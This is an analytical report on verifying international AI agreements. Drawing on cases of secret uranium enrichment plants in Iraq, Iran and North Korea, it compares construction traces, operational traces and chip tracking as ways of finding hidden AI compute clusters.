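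A nuclear bomb typically needs uranium in which about 90 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, compared with 0.7 percent in nature. Most enrichment plants raise the share by passing a gas, uranium hexafluoride, through thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate lighter atoms from heavier ones. Engineers connect the centrifuges in groups called cascades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN nuclear watchdog, inspects declared plants and looks for undeclared ones.

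| Plant | Building began | First operation | Outsiders identified it | Public disclosure | First known clue | Type of clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | Late 1980s | 1990 | Mid-1991 | Mid-1991 | An Iraqi engineer's account | Person |
| Natanz, Iran | About 2000 | June 2003 | By August 2002 | August 2002 | An exiled opposition group's announcement | Person, probably |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or 2007 (disputed) | December 2011 | Early 2009 | September 2009 | Tunneling and secret intelligence | Construction or a person |
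| First plant at Yongbyon, North Korea | April 2009 | By November 2010 | November 2010 | November 2010 | A tour for American visitors | Owner's disclosure |
| Kangson, North Korea | 2001 | Possibly 2003 | Suspected from 2010 | 2018 | A defector's account | Person, probably |
| Second plant at Yongbyon | December 2024 | Early 2026 | By June 2025 | June 2025 | A new building that resembled Kangson | Construction |

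### Iraq and Iran

Iraq separated uranium with electromagnets, a method that uses a lot of electricity and that the United States had used at Oak Ridge. The IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, but did not know about Tarmiya, where the first separators started running in 1990. Coalition aircraft bombed Tarmiya in the 1991 Gulf War without knowing its purpose. After the war, an Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about the separators. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying separator parts away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the program in July. A near-copy of the Tarmiya plant, at Ash Sharqat, was still unfinished, so the two plants are counted as one discovery in the table.

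Inspectors later reported that Tarmiya's power came from a substation with a capacity of about 150 megawatts, the same as the reference facility's demand. Tarmiya drew far less than that before the war because only a few of its separators were running, so it is not an example of a site drawing 150 megawatts unnoticed.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) attributes such failures to an inspection system that concentrated on declared sites. After Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Its strongest version gives inspectors more access and uses tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker finds no known major failure of this version, though a plant that nobody has found would not be counted.

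Natanz became public knowledge during construction, before it had enriched any uranium. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site there, which the group thought was a fuel factory. The group may have had sources inside Iran or help from a foreign intelligence service, and outsiders still disagree about which. In December 2002, American researchers used satellite photographs of large underground halls to identify the site as an enrichment plant. Iran first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge there in June 2003.

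Fordow lies inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American officials said in 2009 that they had watched the tunneling for several years, but did not have enough evidence to conclude that Iran intended the site for centrifuges until early that year. Iran told the IAEA about the site on September 21, 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France announced it. Satellite images could show the digging, but a tunnel has many possible uses, and the officials did not publish the intelligence that convinced them this one was for centrifuges.

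### The two plants at Yongbyon

North Korea built its first known enrichment hall at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex and one of the most closely watched places in the country. IAEA inspectors left on April 16, 2009. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2022) says North Korea later told visitors that work on the hall had begun that month, inside an existing factory for reactor fuel. Because the outer building was already there, satellites had much less construction to record.

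In October 2010, UPI (2010) reported on a study that called finding North Korea's centrifuges a difficult problem. One intelligence official had pointed out that the country had thousands of sites where they could be. A month later, North Korea showed its centrifuge hall to a group of Americans, including the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker. He had expected a couple of dozen centrifuges, but his hosts told the group there were about 2,000.

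Purchasing records had already revealed the program's existence and rough size. Heinonen (2020) cites an analysis of purchases from around 2002 and 2003 that could have supplied 8,000 to 12,000 centrifuges, with later purchases sufficient for several thousand more. Lair and Lewis (2025), in *Suspect Enrichment Facility in the DPRK*, estimate that the country's known plants hold 12,464 centrifuges. The purchases therefore indicated the approximate total but not where the machines were. Similarly, a verifier could know that 100,000 accelerators had gone missing without knowing where they were.

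Construction revealed the second plant within six months. CSIS, a Washington think tank, dates the start of work to mid-December 2024. By April 2025, satellite images showed a central hall about 95 meters long and 24 meters wide. Lair and Lewis compared it with North Korea's older halls and with those at Kahuta in Pakistan, whose director had helped North Korea set up its program. The original halls at Yongbyon and Kahuta are 93 meters long. On June 9, 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the new building resembled Kangson. 38 North judged in *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) that commercial images supported his assessment.

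North Korea unveiled the plant in June 2026. Egypt Independent reports that the IAEA then matched official photographs of the interior with satellite images taken during construction. This is the best example of a plant being discovered through its construction, but analysts could recognize the building only because they already knew its predecessors. It was also near the existing plant, where they were bound to look.

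### The long argument over Kangson

Kangson is the most instructive case because outside analysts debated signs of its operation for six years. The site is a walled complex near Pyongyang with one large main building, whose exterior was complete by January 2003. According to The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018), American intelligence noticed construction in 2007 but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010. If the plant started in 2003, as one estimate suggests, it ran for about seven years before American intelligence suspected its nuclear role.

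*On the Question of Another North Korean Centrifuge Plant* (Albright, 2018) traces the original information to a defector. It is unclear whether the defector's account also prompted the American suspicions in 2010. Albright had a description of the building from more than two government sources but could not locate it. Jeffrey Lewis and colleagues at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, found it after newspapers published its name, Kangson. They knew this was an old name for the nearby town of Chollima, so they examined large buildings there and ruled out those whose purpose they could identify.

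In 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, made the most detailed case that Kangson does not enrich uranium. He thought the site more likely made centrifuge parts. The table compares the evidence.

| Evidence | Why it suggested enrichment | Why it was inconclusive or pointed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
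| Roof heat | The main roof was free of snow in eight winter images from 2017 and 2018, while nearby roofs were white | Workshops are heated too, and some snow had melted in January 2003 while builders were still working inside |
| Vehicles | Large trucks visited regularly and could have carried uranium gas and waste | Governments monitoring the site had not noted any transfers of uranium cylinders |
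| Housing | Apartment blocks of up to seven stories stood out from the simple homes nearby | A machine workshop also needs skilled staff |
| Cooling | No supporting evidence | Air-conditioning units were visible at Yongbyon and Kahuta but not at Kangson |
| Floors | The building could hold thousands of centrifuges | It seemed to have a heavy upper floor, which would be unusual above or below centrifuges |

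None of the operational traces could show whether the site was an enrichment plant. If nearly every enrichment plant and half of all working factories keep their roofs free of snow, a bare roof is only about twice as likely at an enrichment plant as at a working factory. Lewis acknowledged at the time that the team could not tell whether the site was an enrichment plant. Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says* quotes a Korea expert who found European intelligence officials more cautious about the site than American ones.

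The lack of observed cylinder transfers was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Heinonen expected 40 to 60 transfers a year at full capacity, or about one a week. A single photograph would seldom show one, just as it would seldom show the reference facility's weekly truck of spare parts. Heinonen knew that commercial satellites rarely photographed the site, but assumed that governments were watching it continuously. If they were not, they could easily have missed the transfers.

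In September 2024, North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges. NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024) matched the photographs to Kangson with the help of researchers at Middlebury. The IAEA now calls the site an enrichment plant. No inspector has entered it, but those who doubted that it was an enrichment plant were probably wrong.

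Construction evidence also misled outsiders, who could see how North Korea was building but were wrong about how it would use the space. In March 2024, 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* judged a new annex unsuitable for centrifuges because of how builders had divided it up. The IAEA has since reported signs that the annex began enriching uranium in January 2026. The argument about heavy upper floors also looks weaker now, because official photographs show cascades on both floors of the second plant at Yongbyon.

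### Signs of operation at known sites

The IAEA has watched North Korea mainly by satellite since it lost access in 2009. At sites it already knows, it can often tell whether something is running:

- **First enrichment plant at Yongbyon.** The IAEA saw signs consistent with operation, including running cooling units, from early 2012. In August 2021 North Korea removed the outdoor cooling equipment, but other signs of operation continued. An observer who relied on that equipment alone would have wrongly concluded that the plant had shut down.
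- **Light-water reactor.** The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) describes a strong flow of water from the cooling system from October 2023. In December, melting river ice and steam showed that the water was warm and that the reactor had started.
- **Plutonium plant.** In 2016 and 2021, chemical deliveries and the running of a nearby steam plant indicated that North Korea was extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both runs lasted about as long as processing a full load of fuel takes. A shorter run in 2018 suggested maintenance or waste treatment.

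The light-water reactor is the closest of these to an AI cluster in heat output. It is designed to produce 100 megawatts of heat, two thirds of what the reference facility releases. A cluster that discharged its heat into a cold river could leave a similar trace, but one with air-cooled chillers would not. However, the IAEA had known the reactor's location since 2010, when North Korea showed it to the same American visitors, so it knew which stretch of river to watch.

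The most recent annual report, from August 2026, adds that enrichment has started at the Kangson annex. It also estimates that the second Yongbyon plant could hold up to 28 cascades, according to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026). Kurs' *IAEA discovers new uranium enrichment facility in North Korea* reports that North Korea added generators and cooling equipment to the new plant after finishing the exterior, and that the cooling was running by early 2026. In April, CSIS interpreted vehicles and groups of people there as a sign of continuing work inside. Both could be right. A plant can start some equipment while workers are still installing the rest, so traffic alone could not show whether the plant was under construction or operating.

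On November 18, 2026, Grossi reported another extension at Yongbyon, this time to the first plant. AsiaOne's *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026) says North Korea started the work in mid-September and finished the exterior by late October. *UN watchdog voices ‘serious concern’ over upgrades at North Korean nuclear site* (Zwirko, 2026) says NK Pro had noticed the work in September. Grossi also reported that the light-water reactor had been operating since April and that an older plutonium reactor was probably still running. Such hedging is typical of these reports, and the IAEA repeatedly states that without access it cannot confirm what a facility is doing.

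### What six cases can support

In these six cases, people and construction were more useful than operation for finding secret enrichment plants. Operation did not provide the first known clue to any of them. Three of the plants had not started running when outsiders identified them, so operation could have exposed only the other three. An insider exposed one of those, a defector probably exposed another, and the owner disclosed the third.

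Syria's suspected reactor at Dair Alzour would be a seventh case. American officials said in 2008 that photographs from inside the building had helped identify it. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it began operating.

Six cases is a very small sample. Operation could provide the first clue in as many as 39 percent of all cases, and even a random sample of six would still have a 5 percent chance of including none of them (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). These six cases are also not independent. North Korea built three of the plants, and analysts recognized the newest one because they knew the other two.

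Plants that nobody has found are missing from the sample. If the world has had twelve secret enrichment plants and outsiders know of only these six, the detection rate is 50 percent, not 100. The list of first clues would look the same whether there had been six plants or twelve, so it doesn't show how many escape detection.

At least one more plant may exist. The Diplomat reported in 2018 that American intelligence had detected a third secret site in North Korea. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that a South Korean minister counted four operating enrichment facilities in 2025. Lair and Lewis's 2025 list of known plants includes only Kangson and Yongbyon, though the minister may have counted buildings at Yongbyon separately.

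The public record may also understate how often operational traces helped reveal secret plants. An intelligence service that found a plant by measuring its emissions might attribute the discovery to something else, or not announce it, to protect the method.

### Why centrifuge plants are hard to detect once running

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear security scholar at MIT, argues that centrifuges make a secret program "enormously difficult" to detect, partly because the plants can be so small. In a passage that *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes, he says a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and could run on one diesel generator. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it.

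Purchases might not reveal such a plant either. Kemp studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build a basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He therefore thinks governments can no longer rely on technology controls alone and should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

Kangson is much larger than Kemp's example, but it still needs little power. Lair and Lewis estimate that its main building holds 3,936 centrifuges with a yearly output of 15,744 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. Modern commercial centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit. Even if North Korea's older machines used six times as much, their average demand would be:

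15,744 × 300 ÷ 8,760 hours = 540 kilowatts

The reference facility uses nearly 280 times as much. Dill (2015) would not expect a centrifuge plant to show up on Landsat 8 thermal images, so it is unsurprising that the debate over Kangson's heat focused on snow on a roof.

Centrifuge motors also emit radio waves. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, calculates that an unshielded plant with 1,000 centrifuges should be detectable from 0.5 to 3 kilometers away. That range could help a verifier check a suspected building but is much too short for searching a country.

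Kemp's argument is strongest for small plants. A larger plant can leave visible signs of operation, as the cooling units at Yongbyon show, at least for an observer who knows where to look. But Kangson may have run for two decades before North Korea published photographs of its interior, and during that time no operational trace persuaded all the experts.

### Where the comparison with a cluster holds and fails

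The nuclear cases are a better guide to people, parts and vehicles than to electricity and heat. Heinonen estimates that 5 to 10 percent of centrifuges need replacing each year, which would be about 200 to 390 machines at Kangson. In no known case did such routine replacements give a plant away, so a verifier should not expect the reference facility's spare parts to be much help in finding it.

| | Kangson's main building | Reference facility |
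|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Probably under 1 megawatt | 150 megawatts |
| Size | About 6,000 square meters | About 46,000 square meters |
| Machines replaced each year | 200 to 390 centrifuges | 1,000 to 9,000 accelerators |
| Regular deliveries | 40 to 60 uranium cylinders a year | About one truck of parts a week |
| Unique material | Uranium particles | None |
| Main look-alikes | Machine workshops | Declared data centers, cryptocurrency mines |

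Kemp's conclusion therefore does not carry over directly to large AI clusters. In power use and heat, a cluster is closer to a gaseous-diffusion plant than to a centrifuge plant. Gaseous diffusion is an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses about 50 times as much electricity as centrifuges for the same output. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* notes that by 1945 the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Dill found that a Chinese diffusion plant at Jinkouhe stood out as hot in Landsat images.

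In 1958 a CIA consultant used a photograph of a power-grid control room in a Soviet magazine to work out how electricity reached secret nuclear plants in the Urals. The CIA already had a good idea where the plants were, so the photograph mainly helped it estimate their size. This case is still a better precedent for a 150-megawatt cluster than Kangson is, because the plants used enough electricity to affect a whole regional grid.

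In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) likewise considers a large training cluster a fairly visible industrial installation because of its power, cooling and network needs, but adds that the same machines may do both permitted and prohibited work. A verifier who found the reference facility might therefore still have to establish what its owner was using it for. A secret enrichment plant, by contrast, is usually a violation in itself.

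### Uranium particles and environmental sampling

Nuclear inspectors can look for uranium itself. In environmental sampling, they wipe surfaces with clean cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories, which search them for uranium particles as small as a thousandth of a millimeter. The laboratories then measure the share of uranium-235 in each particle. A share well above the natural level of 0.7 percent means somebody enriched the uranium.

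Inspectors can find traces of nuclear material long after a site has closed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that Iran never credibly explained undeclared nuclear material at three sites, which the agency links to a secret program that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran demolished most of the buildings at one of them, Varamin, in 2004, but inspectors still found uranium particles there in 2020.

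Particles can also mislead, because they travel on equipment. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz and at a workshop in Tehran where Iran had tested centrifuges. The IAEA later traced most of them to secondhand parts from Pakistan, so they did not prove that Iran had made weapons-grade uranium.

Sampling also requires access. Inspectors have not been able to take samples at Yongbyon or Kangson since North Korea expelled them in 2009. In Iran, the IAEA (2026) said in June that it had been shut out of the nuclear sites damaged in the June 2025 attacks for almost a year and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Sampling the air outside a centrifuge plant is a poor substitute because the gas in the machines is at very low pressure, so a small leak tends to let air in, not uranium out. Nuclear reactors are easier to detect this way because,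 according to MIT News, they leak small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton.

An AI cluster releases nothing comparable, since its coolant, refrigerant and diesel exhaust are the same as an ordinary data center's. Inspectors who enter while the accelerators are installed can count them and read their serial numbers, which is quicker than laboratory analysis. But if the owner has removed the machines, the empty building might show only that it once housed many computers.

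## Are operational traces better grounds for detection than construction traces?

Operational traces are weaker grounds for detection than construction traces if the verifier is already watching when construction starts. Construction traces are larger, and satellites can record most of them without anyone's permission. Operational traces last longer, but most are small, look ordinary or appear only in private companies' records. They are better grounds when construction ended before monitoring began. They also help a verifier check a building already suspected on other evidence.

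### Every trace compared

The table rates each trace at the reference facility. The last column draws on a distinction in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* between national technical means, which need little or no access to the suspected country, and methods that need its approval. Suppliers' records fall in between, because a government can refuse to hand them over, but an intelligence service may still obtain them.

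| Trace | Strength | Duration | Look-alikes | Can the owner stock up in advance? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Construction** | | | | | |
| Excavation | Strong | Months | Many: any large building project | No | None |
| Trucks and heavy equipment | Strong: about 38 truckloads a weekday | 1–2 years | Many: any large building project | No | None |
| Workforce | Strong: about 1,500 people at the peak | 1–2 years, though builders remember the site | Many: any large building project | No | None for camps and parking lots; otherwise human sources |
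| First purchase of chips and cooling equipment | Strong: 100,000 accelerators | Months to years | Few buyers of that size | Yes, before an agreement starts | Sellers' and customs records |
| Finished chillers, generators and substation | Strong | As long as they stand | Some: declared data centers, cryptocurrency mines, factories | Not applicable | None |
| **Operation** | | | | | |
| Staff | Weak near a city, moderate at a remote site | Years | Very many | No | Human sources |
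| Commuting | Moderate: about 100 parked cars at midday | Years | Very many | No | None |
| Replacement parts | Very weak: one small truck a week | Years | Very many | Yes | Suppliers' records or a view of the gate |
| Coolant and generator fuel | Very weak with grid power | Years | Very many | Yes | Suppliers' records |
| Water for evaporative cooling | Strong, but many designs use almost none | Years | Few | No | Water company's records |
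| Electricity from the grid | Strong: 150 megawatts | Years, without a break | Few | No | Electricity company's records |
| Rhythm of training in the power supply | Strong with a suitable meter | While training runs | Few | No | A meter at the site |
| Data links | Weak for a single training site | Sometimes only hours | Very many | Partly | Telecom company's records |
| Heat | Moderate in sharp thermal images | Years, without a break | Some: smelters, cryptocurrency mines | No | None |
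| Noise and vibration | Moderate nearby | Years, without a break | Many | No | A person or sensor nearby |

Electricity use combines strength and rarity better than any other operational trace, but a foreign verifier cannot read the meters without help. The verifier can observe heat and parked cars without anyone's permission, though a cryptocurrency mine also produces both.

Open searches rely most on finished equipment, a construction trace that remains after the building work ends. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI works from land use maps, gas turbine permits and images of cooling equipment, all of which record what somebody has built or plans to build. Some of this equipment is harder to spot abroad. Epoch AI notes that Chinese substations are often inside a rectangular building, although the cables coming out remain visible.

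### How long the verifier has to look

A trace that lasts for years gives a verifier more chances to notice it, and a simple formula shows how much that is worth. The detection rate, *h*, is the chance per unit of time that a verifier finds a facility still undiscovered. If *h* stays constant, the chance of detection by time *t* is

1 − e^(−*ht*)

The term e^(−*ht*) is the chance that the site has escaped so far. It shrinks by the same proportion every year.

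Suppose the rate is 0.3 a year during two years of building and 0.05 a year during six years of running. These numbers are illustrative, and six years of running is one year longer than in the reference facility.

- **Building alone:** 1 − e^(−0.3 × 2) = 45 percent
- **Running alone:** 1 − e^(−0.05 × 6) = 26 percent
- **Both together:** 1 − e^(−0.6 − 0.3) = 59 percent

The chance of detection depends on the rate multiplied by the time. In this example, running lasts three times as long as building but has only a sixth of the rate, so its total is half as large. To match building, the running rate would have to rise to 0.1 a year, or the site would have to run for twelve years.

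Nobody has measured the yearly rate of detection from either operational or construction traces. The nuclear record is too short to estimate these rates, because the three secret enrichment plants that ran before outsiders identified them had perhaps eight years of undetected operation in total. Even a detection rate of 0.3 a year would leave a 9 percent chance of no detection in that time.

#### Sites finished before monitoring began

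If the owner finished building before anyone started looking, the 45 percent from construction traces is lost and only the 26 percent from operational traces remains. This is the best argument for studying operational traces, since many data centers already exist and an agreement signed now would have to cover them.

The calculation is a little too pessimistic, though. Satellite archives go back years, so a verifier can look for past excavation at a suspected site. The chillers may still be visible, and former builders can still talk. But an archive can't replace everything observers would have learned at the time, because a verifier can't go back to order a sharper image or interview a truck driver at the gate.

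#### Early and late detection

Finding a site during construction also stops it before it has trained anything. The reference facility could train a large model in 100 days. At a detection rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of detecting it from its operation in that time is 1.4 percent. If operation exposes the site within six years, detection comes after 2.9 years on average, long enough for ten such training runs.

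#### If the rate varies between sites

Some hidden sites will be much harder to find than others. Suppose half of them have a detection rate of 0.1 a year while running and the other half have a rate of zero. The average is still 0.05, but the chance of detecting a site within six years is 23 percent, compared with 26 percent if every site had the average rate. After 20 years the figures are 43 and 63 percent. Because half the sites are never detected, the chance can't exceed 50 percent however long the verifier waits.

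Owners who are good at hiding construction may also be good at hiding operation. The sites missed during construction would then be mostly the well-hidden ones, so a second chance to detect them during operation would add less. If half of all sites had twice the illustrative detection rates and the rest could not be found at all, the combined chance of detection would be 42 percent instead of 59.

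### What one positive test is worth

A verifier also has to separate the hidden site from its look-alikes. Suppose one of 2,000 candidate buildings hides a cluster. A test gives a positive result for 95 percent of hidden sites (its sensitivity) and for 5 percent of innocent ones (false alarms). Bayes' rule gives the probability that a building with a positive result is the hidden one:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 1,999) = 0.9 percent

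The test sounds accurate, but it produces about 100 false alarms, and at most one of the positive results is correct.

Further tests help a great deal if their errors are independent. Each positive result multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. The odds start at 1 to 1,999 and reach about 3.4 to 1 after three positive results. The last two columns of the table show what happens if each later test also flags half of the innocent sites that the earlier tests flagged.

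| Positive tests | False alarms left, independent errors | Probability of a hidden site | False alarms left, shared errors | Probability of a hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.9% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 5 | 15% | 50 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 77% | 25 | 3.3% |

With shared errors, three positive tests give only a 3.3 percent probability that the verifier has found a hidden site, compared with 77 percent if the errors are independent. If the errors overlapped completely, the second and third tests would add no information. Requiring three positive results also makes the verifier more likely to miss a hidden site, which has only an 86 percent chance (0.95³) of producing all three even when the tests are independent.

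Errors overlap when the same innocent activity causes several traces. A cryptocurrency mine draws steady power, gives off heat and receives little freight, so a verifier who checks all three will get three false alarms from one mine. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and electricity records independent channels that together narrow the search more than either does alone. Their claim is reasonable for a site disguised as an ordinary building, since the disguise does not change its electricity records. It is less true for data centers and mines, which show up in both.

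The most valuable second test is therefore one that the most common look-alikes would pass. For a suspected cryptocurrency mine, that might mean checking whether its claimed output appears in the currency's public records. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can verify mining results quickly and with near certainty. For a suspected smelter, it would mean checking the freight.

By the same arithmetic, if a good register of known sites let the verifier rule out 1,900 of the 2,000 candidates, a single positive test would raise the probability to 16 percent, about the same as two independent positive tests without the register.

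### How small a site can satellites find?

Satellite surveillance works well for large, undisguised sites and fails for small ones, but there is little evidence for where the boundary lies. Most of it comes from Joshua Clymer's image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, according to the July 2026 analysis by Koopmanschap and Barten. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

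Their account gives neither the number of sites in the sample nor a false-alarm rate. If the sample had 20 sites above 10 megawatts, a classifier that normally missed one in seven would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding all 20. The gap between 3.2 and 10 megawatts also leaves the exact boundary uncertain. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can apply Bayes' rule to a building the classifier flags.

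Koopmanschap and Barten attribute the boundary to what stands outside the building. Their data center counts come from *Compute at Scale* and probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it appears | Data centers worldwide above this power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings | 335–1,325 |
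| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | 43% of US commercial buildings | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100s fits in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter container that has no distinctive exterior features.

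Some large AI sites, such as Abilene, have air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers. The number of units at these sites stands out, since no hospital needs dozens of large chillers. The reference facility is fifteen times the 10-megawatt boundary, so an undisguised version should be easy to recognize.

Smaller sites also have more look-alikes. With 30,000 candidates instead of 2,000, three independent positive tests would raise the probability that a candidate is a hidden site to only 19 percent, and the verifier would need a fourth to reach 81 percent.

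### Construction as the best window

The argument for concentrating on construction is that a hidden project needs many outsiders, a lot of freight and open ground at the same time only while it is being built. Consistent with this, the Federation of American Scientists' satellite images revealed more at the unfinished site in Ajman than at the working one in Memphis.

An underwater data center is an extreme case. Teague and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that a cluster like the reference facility would need 75 to 100 capsules of about 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Making the pressure vessels would require skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables such a site would need. Most of those ships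 carry transponders that report their position, and radar satellites can spot ships that switch theirs off.

Once the capsules are on the seabed, neither cameras nor radar can detect them, and their heat and hum are hard to pick out. Teague and colleagues therefore consider detection much more likely during construction or maintenance than in between.

Relying on construction traces has a weakness, because laying the cable would leave no distinctive trace if it happened before monitoring began or resembled ordinary commercial work. Maintenance could partly make up for that. With 1,000 accelerators in each of 100 capsules, each capsule would lose about 30 a year at the middle failure rate. If the owner raised every capsule once a year for repairs, a crane barge would lift about two a week. Each lift would be an operational trace as visible as the original installation.

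On land, the balance may shift toward operational traces. Teague and colleagues think a state would find it easier to put a cluster underground or in an apparently ordinary industrial building than underwater. Such sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones once they exist, but harder to notice during construction. The table uses made-up detection rates to show how much this could matter over two years of construction and six of operation.

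| Type of site | Rate while building | Rate while running | Found while building | Found from running alone | Found in either phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hidden site | 0.3 | 0.05 | 45% | 26% | 59% |
| Underwater | 0.6 | 0.02 | 70% | 11% | 73% |
| Disguised as a factory | 0.1 | 0.1 | 18% | 45% | 55% |

Construction offers the best chance of detection in two of the three cases. For the disguised factory, most of the chance comes from operation, because its building work looks like any other factory's, while its electricity use and freight do not fit its stated business. Since Teague and colleagues regard a disguised building as an easier option than an underwater site, a verifier needs to watch for signs of operation as well as construction.

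### More time and more witnesses

One argument for giving operational traces more weight is that construction happens once, whereas a facility emits heat, uses electricity and needs people every day it runs. A verifier who misses a site this year can try again next year with better cameras. New evidence also accumulates as staff leave and suppliers change, and an upgrade may bring back the heavy traffic of the construction phase.

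Operators are also better-informed witnesses than builders because they know more about the computers, and the developers who use the cluster know even more about its purpose. Baker and colleagues counted 529 named contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many data center staff and suppliers.

One reply is that a longer operating period helps only if each year brings a real chance of detection. A hundred more photographs of the same roof add little if the first hundred showed nothing unusual. Many of the witnesses available during operation are former builders, so their testimony is evidence from construction. Automation could further reduce the number of developers and operators, although Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, overseers and maintenance staff.

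Still, operational traces can show that a building is in use now, which finished chillers cannot, and the detection-rate formula leaves out this advantage. Operational traces are therefore more useful for checking suspicious buildings than for finding them. A verifier cannot photograph every parking lot in a country each week, but it can easily watch six suspicious buildings.

### Tracking the chips instead

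Scher and Thiergart doubt that either kind of trace is reliable enough, because a state could divide the reference facility's chips among 20 sites, each smaller than any that Clymer's classifier found. They also argue that chips are closer to what an agreement would regulate, and chips come from fewer than 20 factories. More than 80 percent of data center electricity goes to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every medium or large data center would find no AI chips in most of them, and some would hold classified government networks.

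Improving technology makes the sites smaller still. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that, each year, better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued and the owner could buy new chips, training that needs 150 megawatts today would need about 31 next year and 6.5 the year after. The largest developers would benefit too, so a small hidden site might match today's frontier but still trail them.

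Dividing a cluster does not automatically protect it, though. If each of the 20 sites had a twentieth of the original detection rate, the chance of finding at least one would still be 59 percent. The owner gains only if the rate per site falls by more than a factor of 20. The classifier failed completely below 10 megawatts, which suggests the rate might fall that far, at least for detection by satellite. But 20 sites also need 20 crews and connections between them.

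#### Chips that nobody can account for

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking chips not yet sold remains effective however small a hidden cluster is, because it follows individual chips. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory and one makes the most advanced lithography machines, so in the worst case governments could stop chip production. Theft in transit would become a bigger problem as the number of chips needed for a violation fell.

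The weak point is the chips already sold, 4.5 million of which Epoch AI could not match to an owner. Of these, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to others, including many small companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips, or 5 percent of the world total, to stay unaccounted for. Most of those are probably in ordinary use.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about what governments could find. Its 2026 scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in data centers too large to hide, and the governments would trace the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia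 and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker.

The group's Covert Project Supplement considers a case in which China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so that range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million, or 2 to 28 reference facilities. One branch of the scenario assumes about 500,000.

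These are forecasters' judgments about a future with competent governments, and the group describes them as very uncertain. They differ from Koopmanschap and Barten's 5 percent partly because governments could demand customer records that independent researchers cannot see. Still, 1.5 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count would be about 300,000, three times as many as the reference facility holds.

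The AI Futures Project thinks a hidden share that small would be tolerable for a while. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project with 1.5 percent of the computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on how much the project could learn from research elsewhere, because better algorithms can spread to a hidden project even when new chips cannot.

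#### Using the count to guide the search

Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction as well as chips, which makes sense because a count of missing chips does not show where they are.

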